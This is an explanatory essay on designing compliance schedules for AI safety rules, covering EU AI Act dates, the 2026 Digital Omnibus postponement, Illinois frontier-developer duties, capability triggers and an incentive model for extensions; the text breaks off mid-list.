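# Designing compliance deadlines and exemptions in safety standards for advanced AI systems

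## The parts of a compliance schedule and who sets them for AI

A compliance schedule is the part of a law, treaty or standard that sets when each duty begins, who may meet it late, and what happens to those who do not meet it. Governments have long written such schedules for railways, car exhausts, medical devices, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and they now write them for artificial intelligence. Many of the newest duties fall on *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

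A single duty can show all the parts. Suppose a legislature wants every frontier developer to have an outside auditor check its safety controls each year. It could write the duty with a date and no way round it:

> Every frontier developer shall publish an independent auditor's report on its safety controls by 1 January 2028 and once a year after that. A developer that has not published its report may not release a new model until it does.

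Or it could keep that date and say who may miss it:

> By 1 January 2028, and every year after that, every frontier developer shall publish an independent auditor's report on its safety controls. The regulator shall give a developer six more months for its first report if the developer shows, by 1 October 2027, that it has hired a qualified auditor and that the auditor cannot finish in time. The regulator may renew the extension on fresh evidence. During an extension, the developer shall tell the regulator every two months whether the auditor has received access to its models, finished testing them and delivered a draft. No first report may come later than 1 January 2029. A developer that has not published its report and does not hold an extension may not release a new model until it publishes.

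Both texts are inventions, although the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a real audit duty that resembles the shorter one.

### Five questions for the drafter

Whichever version the legislature prefers, its drafter must decide when the duty applies, whether anyone may comply late, what a late party must show, who is fully exempt, and what happens when a party misses the deadline.

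The shorter version sets a *fixed deadline*, a calendar date on which a duty applies to everyone, with no relief written into the rule. A drafter who doubts that developers can do everything at once might prefer *staged limits*, a series of fixed deadlines that each make the same duty stricter. The 2028 report could cover only a developer's paperwork. The 2029 report could add the auditor's own tests of released models, and the 2030 report could extend those tests to models that the developer uses in-house. The European Union's AI Act has a similar-looking timetable, but it brings in different duties on different dates, so a company that has met the earlier dates may have done little of the work for the later ones.

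A *trigger* is the date, event or measured capability that makes a duty apply. The audit duty could begin on a calendar date, when a developer releases its first frontier model, or when one of its models passes a set score on a test of breaking into computer networks. Illinois combines a date with an event, so its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

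A triggering event may never happen, and the party that would bear the duty can sometimes influence whether it does. A schedule can therefore include a *longstop date*, the latest date on which a duty can start, regardless of any trigger or extension. If the audit duty were to begin only when the regulator published an auditing standard, and the regulator never finished the standard, a longstop date of 1 January 2029 would start the duty anyway. In the longer text above, the same date limits renewals, since two six-month extensions use up all of 2028.

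Late compliance can be lawful in more than one way. A *conditional extension* gives extra time to a party that meets conditions stated in the rule. In the example, the conditions are a signed auditor and proof that the auditor cannot finish, so a developer that has hired no auditor by October gets no extra time. During a *grace period*, the duty already applies, but the authorities do not yet enforce it or it does not yet bind some of the parties. The AI Act has a grace period for providers of general-purpose models, who came under their main duties on 2 August 2025 but faced no fines under the Act until a year later. Providers did not have to apply for that year or show any work to get it.

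A late party can show what is required of it only if there was something to check before the final deadline. A *milestone* is a checkable intermediate result due before full compliance, such as the auditor's access to the models or the delivery of a draft. A *progress report* is a periodic statement, to the regulator or the public, of which milestones the developer has met or missed. Without milestones, a report tends to become an untestable assurance that work is under way. If the regulator never asks about a milestone, it will learn of a miss only when the final date passes.

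An *exemption* is a rule that excludes a class of systems, uses or developers from a duty. It might cover every developer with revenue below a set sum. A *waiver* is a decision that releases one named party or system from a duty, usually for a limited time. For example, the regulator might waive the 2028 audit for a developer whose models run on a classified government network if no auditor yet has the necessary clearance. That developer would owe no report for 2028, whereas a developer with an extension must still deliver one later.

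A *legacy rule* (also called grandfathering) spares systems already on the market when a duty begins from that duty, either permanently or temporarily. For example, under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives older high-risk systems a "grace period", which is a legacy rule in the sense used here.

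Both versions of the audit duty end with a *default consequence*, which takes effect automatically if the developer misses a deadline and the regulator has not granted an extension. Here, the developer loses the right to release a new model, without an official having to open a case first. A fine that a prosecutor may choose not to seek is a penalty but not a default consequence, and a developer deciding whether to delay compliance will treat the two differently.

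### Who sets the dates for AI

In late 2026, the European Union, some US states, the US federal government and AI developers themselves set compliance schedules for advanced AI.

**The European Union** has the most detailed timetable. The AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter disclosure duties on some others, and leaves the rest alone. Of its thirteen chapters, one covers general-purpose AI models, and others set up the supervising authorities and the penalties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated, gives the main dates as they stand after the 2026 amendment.

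| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance; penalties, apart from fines on providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules then applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market |
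| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The Act classes an AI system as *high-risk* if it falls into either of two groups. The Annex III group is defined by what the system is for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. The Annex I group covers AI that is a product already regulated by European product-safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The classification therefore depends on the system's use or the product involved, not on how capable the underlying technology is.

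The other category, the *general-purpose AI model*, is defined by capability. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The large language models behind OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Mistral's products all qualify. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of the European Union's Act, distinguishes the model from the AI system so that companies can tell which rules bind them. One company can easily face both sets of rules. A firm that trains a large language model has had duties for the model since August 2025. If it also sells a recruitment tool built on that model, the tool is a high-risk system with a first compliance date in December 2027.

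European dates also depend on documents that lawmakers do not write. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a type of European technical standard, is legally presumed to comply with the law. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for high-risk systems at the European Commission's request. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It directs providers of those models to a code of practice, a practical guide to compliance that carries no such presumption. A company may therefore have a legal deadline well before the standard that would make it easier to meet is available.

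**US states** set their dates by statute. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, when its governor signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states require large frontier developers to adopt a safety framework, publish reports on their models, report serious incidents and file disclosure statements. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

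**The US federal government** relies mostly on agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies undertake to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. An executive order of June 2026 comes closer to a schedule. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it asks for a month of access to advanced models, counted back from their release, where an earlier draft had 90 days.

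**Frontier developers** write their own schedules in documents usually called safety frameworks. Illinois law defines such a framework as the developer's documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Some frameworks contain dated goals, which the company chooses and can revise. From 2028, Illinois will limit this freedom by requiring large developers to comply with their published frameworks or face a legal penalty. They must also publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

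### The trade-off

A fixed deadline is easy to enforce. If audit reports are due by 1 January 2028, the regulator can check the next day whether each developer has published one. But some developers may be unable to meet the deadline. If ten need audits and the qualified auditors can complete only six in time, four will miss it, and the regulator must either punish them for a shortage they did not cause or ignore the violations.

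A deadline that can move fits the circumstances better than a fixed one, but it also invites delay. The four developers get their extra months and the audits take place. But a developer that expects an extension has less reason to book an auditor early, and an audit firm with no early bookings has less reason to hire. The expectation of an extension may therefore partly cause the auditor shortage that justifies it.

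Whoever sets a fixed deadline can also change it. A company can revise its framework on its own. A legislature has to pass a new law, which is slower and more public, but the European Union did this in July 2026, when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems days before they were due to apply.

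## Choosing the date or event that makes a duty apply

A duty in an AI safety standard can begin on a calendar date, a set time after the technical standards that support it are ready, or when a model passes a test of what it can do. The European Union chose between the first two options when it postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, largely because the supporting standards were late. Eight months earlier, the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had suggested that the rules begin a set time after the standards were ready. The member states' governments and the European Parliament preferred two calendar dates.

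| Trigger | Who controls it | How someone could manipulate it | What a firm can plan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The legislature | Lobbying for a postponement | An exact day, unless the legislature changes it |
| Outside event, such as publication of a standard | Whoever produces the event, or certifies that it has happened | Slowing the work, or certifying it too early or too late | A notice period after the event, and a last date if the rule has a longstop |
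| Measured capability | Whoever runs and interprets the test, often the developer | Testing late, testing weakly, or contesting the result | The level that starts the duty, but not the day |

A duty tied to a calendar date takes effect without any further decision, and a company can hire staff and sign contracts years ahead to meet it. But lawmakers choose the date before they know how long preparation will take, and any firm that wants more time can ask them to postpone it.

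How well an event trigger works depends on who controls the event. The start of the Illinois audit duty depends partly on when a company crosses the revenue and computing thresholds. The company has some control over both figures, but few companies would give up $500 million in revenue to avoid an audit. A duty that began with a model's first public release would be much easier to avoid, since a developer could delay the release and let only its own staff use the model. When the trigger depends on someone else's work, such as a technical standard, the company may have no influence on the timing, or it may have a good deal if it sends experts to the committee that writes the standard.

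### The European standards and the Commission's trigger

The AI Act of 2024 set two start dates for its requirements on high-risk systems: 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements on accuracy or human oversight mean for, say, a tool that ranks job applicants. It also has no presumption of compliance if an authority disagrees.

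In May 2023 the Commission asked the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, which would have left providers sixteen months to adapt before the first high-risk rules applied. According to the European Parliament briefing, the bodies missed that deadline, and in June the Commission moved it to August 2025, which they also missed. According to the law firm MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the committee drafting the standards then indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the rules for Annex III uses were due to apply.

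The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, described other problems besides the missing standards. Member states had been slow to designate national authorities and the outside bodies that assess products, and companies lacked guidance and compliance tools. The Commission warned that these delays could raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. It estimated that all its amendments together, including the new timing, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

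It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept, since the proposal replaced a fixed date with a triggering event, and simply postponing the date was an obvious alternative. Several governments soon asked for a postponement.

The Commission's trigger worked in steps:

1. Support for compliance becomes available. It could include harmonised standards, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines.
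2. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that the support is adequate.
3. The high-risk rules apply to Annex III uses 6 months after that decision, and to Annex I products 12 months after it.
4. If the Commission adopts no decision, or adopts it too late to make a difference, the rules apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The last step is the longstop, and William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), another law firm's guide, reproduces its wording. If the Commission had confirmed the support on 15 January 2027, the rules would have applied to recruitment software on 15 July 2027 and to AI in medical devices on 15 January 2028. Confirmation on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect, because both notice periods would have ended after the longstop dates. To bring the rules forward, the Commission would have had to decide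 before 2 June 2027 for Annex III and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

Under this design the Commission, not the standards bodies, controlled the start date, and it had a lot of discretion. It could have found guidelines adequate while most of the standards were missing, or waited for the last standard when the others were ready. Germany's government raised this in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' remarks from February. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the law to set criteria for adequacy and give member states a stronger role in judging it, since their authorities supervise high-risk systems.

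The Commission was also responsible for providing some of the support. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026, and Denmark pointed out later that month that the Commission had missed the deadline. An authority in that position has little incentive to confirm early that the support is ready, because it would then have to answer every company that finds the support inadequate. If it waits, the duty will eventually apply on the longstop date without its confirmation.

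Companies' main objection was that they could not plan. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published two days after the proposal, warned that the uncertain timing could make matters more complex. A provider drawing up its budget on 2 January 2027 would have had eleven months until the longstop for Annex III, but a Commission decision the next day would have cut that to six. A cautious provider would have prepared for the earlier date, perhaps spending money before the standards existed, while one that planned for the longstop might have had to rush.

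### Why the longstops became fixed dates

By 18 February 2026 the Council's Cypriot presidency, which chaired the governments' negotiations, had circulated a compromise text that removed the trigger and kept the two longstops as ordinary dates. Ireland commented that fixed, predictable extensions were essential for legal certainty. Estonia wanted clear, fixed deadlines rather than flexible ones. Germany accepted that harmonised standards were indispensable and thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction, but expected the mechanism to add complexity and prolong the uncertainty. Germany preferred to give both groups of systems a flat twelve months. Austria preferred to let the requirements start on time and delay only the penalties, much as the Act had already done for general-purpose models.

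Denmark supported the fixed dates but noticed that the draft, which was meant to give companies more time, also postponed the Commission's duty to publish the overdue classification guidelines. That duty was in the block of high-risk provisions that the draft moved as a whole. Denmark asked that companies have the guidelines at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. Estonia went further and proposed a sentence obliging the Commission to provide standards, common specifications and guidelines before the new deadlines.

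Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for Annex III uses would have applied.

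Finland had warned of this in February, when it objected to additions that would push adoption closer to August, because companies and public bodies needed notice well before then. For eight months, a provider of recruitment software had a legal deadline of 2 August 2026 and good reason to think that date would be dropped. A provider that ignored the proposal risked paying for compliance work before the standards existed, while one that relied on it risked being in breach if the negotiations overran. A calendar date is predictable only while firms believe that the legislature will not change it, and the Union had just given them reason to doubt that.

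Fixing the dates also ruled out an earlier start. If the standards committee had finished in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed the support at once, the Annex III rules would have applied in June 2027, five to six months before the date now in the law. The Annex I rules would have applied in December 2027, seven to eight months early. By October 2026, with all but one of the standards unfinished, that chance looked slim. The Commission could have acted on guidelines alone, but given its record with the classification guidelines, it would have been unwise to count on that. Fixing the dates therefore gave up little in exchange for certainty. It would have given up more if the standards had been nearly finished, because the public would then have waited months for protections companies could already provide.

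### What the final text asks of the Commission

Parliament and Council gave their reasons in recital 40 of the amending regulation, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces in full. They blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. They added that the Commission should ensure that supporting measures are in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. That phrase would be hard to enforce because it specifies neither a date nor a document.

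Denmark got part of what it wanted. The amended Article 113, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes Article 6(5), the provision on classification guidelines, from the postponement, but it does not require the guidelines to come six months before the rules.

Other parts of the regulation do give the Commission dates:

| What the Commission must produce | Due | Time before the related rules apply |
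|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for companies with high-risk AI in Annex I products | 1 August 2027 | One year |
| Legal acts saying where product-safety law already covers a requirement of the AI Act | 2 August 2027 | One year |
| Guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 September 2027 | Three months, for Annex III uses |

The maker of an AI-based medical device should therefore have a year to work with the documents meant for it. A provider of recruitment software gets the monitoring template three months before its own deadline, whereas Denmark sought six months for the classification guidelines. The shorter period is defensible because monitoring after sale may need less preparation than redesigning a product, but a provider still has to build the monitoring system before it can fill in the template.

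If the Commission misses any of these dates, the high-risk rules still apply on schedule. This protects the fixed date from a repeat of 2025, but companies bear the consequences when officials are late, which gives them an argument for another postponement. In October 2026, the standards bodies had fourteen months left before the Annex III rules apply. Another postponement would delay the duties and also exempt more systems from them, because the Act's legacy rule spares most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin.

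### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger ties the duty to the danger more directly than a trigger based on a standards committee's progress, which has little to do with how dangerous AI models are becoming. Many developers' safety frameworks use the same idea in *if-then commitments*: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, then the developer will put certain protections in place before going further.

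Suppose a legislature wants to require strict protection against theft for any model that can break into computer networks without human help. If it chose a calendar date, the duty might bind developers years before any model had the ability, or a year after the first one did. With a capability trigger, the duty applies once a model has the ability, provided that a test detects it. The drafter then has to specify the ability, the test used as a proxy for it, the score that triggers the duty, who runs the test and how often.

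OpenAI uses such a trigger in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which assigns models levels of cyber capability, including "High" and, above that, "Critical". In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as High for the first time, as a precaution. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and that it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

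OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the capability, some weeks before it concluded that the model had it. A legislature could use a similar trigger and apply the duty unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. Inconclusive tests would then count against the developer, giving it a reason to run better ones. If the law instead required proof that a model is dangerous, a developer would benefit from leaving the tests inconclusive.

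A capability trigger can also give developers little warning. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, and a developer may need longer than that to find an auditor, agree on access and build new security controls. A law can give developers some extra time by attaching preparatory duties to the lower level. For example, it could require a developer with a High model to sign a contract with the auditor it will need for a Critical one.

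In a voluntary framework, the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the consequences. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company may weaken the response it has committed to even when the capability that triggers it stays the same.

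People can disagree about what the evidence on a model's capabilities means even when the developer is candid. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements may be right, because helping a capable group requires less capability than enabling a new kind of weapon. But a regulator could not have determined from a score alone whether the model had crossed the threshold.

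One problem with numerical scores is *saturation*, which occurs when the best models come so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Nobody proposes to regulate AI by its mathematics scores, but if a law had set thresholds at 50% and 90% on such a test, models would have passed both in fourteen months, and the law would have had no higher threshold for identifying a more capable model. Epoch had also found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so a threshold written for the original set would have relied partly on faulty questions.

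A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages what it remembers between steps. On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra was tested with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well AI learns unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A duty that began at 80% would have applied only with the second harness. OpenAI was trying to get a high score, but a developer that faced a legal duty above 80% would have an incentive to use the plainer harness.

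Illinois avoids most of these disputes by counting the computing operations used to train a model. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the hardware and time used. However, the count does not measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, a developer may reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The count is therefore best used to decide which developers must run capability tests, and the test results to decide which further duties they have.

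### How much capability can change during a delay

Since a postponement moves the date and not the technology, a drafter should ask what will have changed by the time the duty applies. If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows over a delay by a factor of

2^(length of the delay ÷ doubling time).

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure suited to this calculation, called the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

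METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated it at 4.2 months, using the stricter standard of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic estimated it at roughly four months.

| Length of delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
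|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months (Annex I products) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16 months (Annex III uses) | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |

At the faster rate, the length of tasks that the best model can complete would double four times during the sixteen-month postponement. If it started at twelve hours, it would reach 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. At the slower rate, it would reach about 59 hours, or a week and a half of work. Even at the slower rate, a duty designed around today's models would first apply to noticeably different ones.

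The calculation has serious limits. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could yet verify most of the growth just described. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but that equals less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. The larger problems are that METR's tasks come mainly from software work, that a model which fails half the time may be of little practical use, and that a past trend may not continue. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

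The growth factor also does not measure harm in many of the areas that the European postponement covers. A tool that ranks job applicants can discriminate even if it cannot work alone for a week, and its discrimination does not grow in proportion to the best models' horizons. The harm from that delay depends more on how many people such tools assess in the meantime. The arithmetic applies far better to the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force and remained so. The growth shown in the table would be a much greater concern if a legislature postponed an audit of frontier developers' security controls by sixteen months.

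### Drafting the trigger

For most duties, a calendar date is the best starting point because nobody has to certify that it has arrived and firms can plan around it most easily. An event is worth using when the duty would make little sense without work done by others, and when a possible earlier start is worth the uncertainty. The drafter should then choose an event that anyone can check. Anyone can check whether the regulator has published a standard, but not whether "adequate measures in support of compliance are available", unless the law also defines adequacy.

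**Every event trigger needs a longstop date.** The longstop should come with a fallback, so that a company knows what to comply with if the missing document never arrives. In the audit example, the drafter could write:

> This duty applies six months after the regulator publishes an auditing standard, or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. The regulator shall publish a draft standard by 1 January 2028 and the final standard by 1 July 2028. If there is no final standard on 1 January 2029, auditors shall use the draft or, if there is no draft, the developer's published safety framework.

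The audits start early if the regulator finishes early, and developers still have six months before the longstop date even if the regulator finishes on its last permitted day.

**The regulator needs deadlines too.** The drafter can set them by counting back from the companies' deadline. If companies need six months to work with a document, the regulator's deadline should fall at least six months before theirs. When the legislature moves the companies' deadline, it should check separately whether the regulator's deadlines should move too. Denmark's objection shows how easily one amendment can postpone both. A regulator that misses its deadline should also have to tell the legislature within a month what is missing and when it will be ready, because a fallback limits the damage but gives officials little reason to finish.

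Duties triggered by a model's capabilities also need a fixed start date, because a test may never clearly show that a model has the capability. A law could apply its strictest security duties to any model for which the developer cannot rule out a specified cyber capability, and to every large frontier developer's newest model from 1 January 2029, whatever the tests find. The law should specify the test version and the harness, and require someone other than the developer to run the test before the developer deploys the model internally. The regulator should review the test every six months and replace it once the best models score above, say, 90%. Until the replacement is ready, any model above that score should be treated as having the capability.

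## Deciding whether a deadline should be fixed or extendable

After choosing a start date, a drafter must decide whether firms that are not ready may have more time. Firms respond to that decision long before the date arrives, because how much they spend on preparing depends on what they expect to happen if they are late.

### The case for a fixed deadline

A fixed deadline is easy to enforce because the regulator does not have to judge how hard a firm tried, whether a supplier caused the delay or whether a better-run company would have met the date. Firms also know that their competitors face the same deadline. This matters when compliance is expensive, since a developer that pays for its audit on time is at a disadvantage to a rival that persuaded the regulator to give it another year.

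In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, which settle what the law requires before people act, from standards, which leave an official or a judge to work that out afterwards. "Publish by 1 January 2028" is a rule in this sense, and "publish as soon as reasonably possible" is a standard. Kaplow argues that rules take more effort to write but less to apply, so they are better when the same question will come up often. The choice therefore depends partly on how many firms the duty covers. An authority would have little time for other work if it had to assess every recruitment software seller's reasons for delay. The Illinois audit duty covers only a few large developers, so a regulator could look closely at each of them.

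A fixed date makes lobbying harder to hide, since only a public vote of the legislature can move it. If extensions are allowed, companies can also lobby the official who grants them, and that official can give one company more time with little publicity.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a further reason to limit the authorities' discretion in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government's best plan today may no longer be its best choice later, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people expect that once houses are there, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood. So they build, and the government then builds the dam.

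A compliance date is hard to enforce when many firms miss it. Before the date, the legislature wants firms to believe that there will be no relief, so that they prepare. If many are still unready when the date arrives, punishment can no longer make them prepare on time and may close useful businesses, so relief looks sensible. Firms that foresee this prepare less, and the European postponement of 2026 gave them another reason to expect relief.

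The problem is worse under *technology forcing*, which Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The firms' own progress is then the main evidence of whether the standard is feasible. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, used game theory to analyse how carmakers behave under such rules. Carmakers are tempted to hold back, because one that demonstrates a working device proves that the standard is achievable and must then fit the device to its cars. If no carmaker demonstrates one, the case for postponement grows. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The case was settled. A fixed deadline removes the incentive to look unready, as long as firms believe it will not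 be extended.

### The case for a conditional extension

That belief is hard to sustain when nobody knows whether the date is achievable. If a legislature sets a date years ahead and allows for the slowest firm, every other firm gets time it does not need. If it sets an ambitious date and the technology disappoints, enforcement could mean shutting down most of an industry, which no government is likely to do. The government then grants relief in a hurry, usually to every firm, including those that never tried to comply. In 2015 the US Congress postponed the deadline for positive train control, a system that brakes trains automatically, when most railways were about to miss it.

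A conditional extension lets the legislature keep the ambitious date for firms that can meet it and excuse only those that have a good reason. Trade treaties contain a similar provision, the *escape clause*, which lets a government temporarily suspend a commitment. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments cannot foresee the pressure they will face at home. They added that using the clause must impose some burden on the government, or governments will use it all the time. A compliance schedule can also impose a burden on firms that take an extension, such as a weaker requirement that they must meet during the extra time.

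An extension procedure also gives the regulator information, because a firm that wants more time has to show what work it has done. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, the historian Vinsel studies the hearings that the US Environmental Protection Agency held between 1972 and 1975 on requests to delay car emission standards, and treats them as a way for the regulator to produce knowledge. If a deadline is fixed and firms don't have to report their progress, an agency may not learn how far the technology has come until the date passes.

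### When an extension encourages work

Both arguments turn on what a firm expects, and a small model can show where one outweighs the other. A firm either prepares for a deadline or does nothing. Five quantities describe its position:

- *c* is the cost of getting ready.
- *L* is the loss from missing the deadline without an excuse, including fines and lost sales.
- *p* is the probability that a firm which makes an honest effort still misses the deadline.
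- *r* is the probability that such a firm then gets an extension.
- *f* is the probability that an idle firm gets one.

An idle firm always misses the deadline and escapes the loss only if it gets an extension, so its expected cost is (1 − f)L. A firm that prepares pays c for certain. It also suffers the loss if it fails and the regulator refuses relief, which adds p(1 − r)L. Preparing is the cheaper choice when

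c < L[(1 − f) − p(1 − r)].

The right-hand side is the most a firm would spend on getting ready. Suppose readiness costs 40, missing the deadline without an excuse costs 100, and half of all honest efforts fail.

| Relief policy | r | f | Most a firm would spend | Does it prepare at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 0 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| A coin toss for every firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | No |
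| Relief mostly for firms that tried | 0.9 | 0.1 | 85 | Yes |
| Relief for most firms that ask | 0.9 | 0.6 | 35 | No |

The last two policies treat the diligent firm identically and differ only in how often an idle firm is excused, but that difference determines whether firms prepare. **An extension helps only if the regulator can tell effort from idleness.** Specifically, it gives firms a stronger incentive than a fixed deadline when p × r is greater than f. In the example, the extension does more harm than good if the regulator excuses more than 45% of idle firms.

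The condition also implies that an extension suits duties that firms often fail to meet despite honest effort. If honest effort fails only one time in ten, a firm facing a fixed deadline would spend up to 90 on getting ready. Relief that reaches 90% of honest failures would raise that figure only if fewer than 9% of idle firms also got it, and few regulators could be so accurate. If honest effort fails seven times in ten, a fixed deadline supports spending of only 30, so the firm does nothing, because it would probably suffer the loss even if it tried. Relief that reaches 90% of honest failures and 10% of idle firms raises the figure to 83, and the firm prepares.

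The coin toss describes both a careless regulator and a fixed deadline that firms do not believe in. If firms think there is an even chance that the legislature will postpone the date for everyone, r and f are both 0.5, and the most they would spend falls from 50 to 25. In the example, preparation is no longer worthwhile once firms put the chance of a general postponement above one in five. Leaving out an extension clause therefore does not guarantee the result in the first row of the table.

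The model's most serious omission is the harm to the public during the delay. Suppose there are a hundred identical firms, and any firm that misses the deadline without an excuse must stop selling. With or without well-aimed relief, all hundred prepare and fifty succeed. Without relief, the other fifty stop selling. With it, only five stop, and forty-five keep selling products that do not yet meet the standard. The extension spares those forty-five firms a loss of 100 each, so if each firm's late product does the public more than 100 of harm, the extension does more harm than it prevents. If the loss is a fine, the comparison favours the extension even less, because the state receives whatever the firm pays.

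The model also treats each firm in isolation. In practice, a penalty becomes less credible as more firms miss the deadline together, and one firm's extension can hurt a competitor that paid to comply on time. The model further assumes that a firm either prepares or idles, but firms can do part of the work.

### The US Clean Air Act

The December 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act combined a fixed deadline with a conditional extension. They required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 standards allowed. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the emission-control industry body MECA.

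Manufacturers could ask the EPA for one extra year, which the law called a suspension. The federal appeals court ruling that tested this clause, the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), lists four conditions. The EPA could grant the year only if it found that:

1. the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the industry had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standard;
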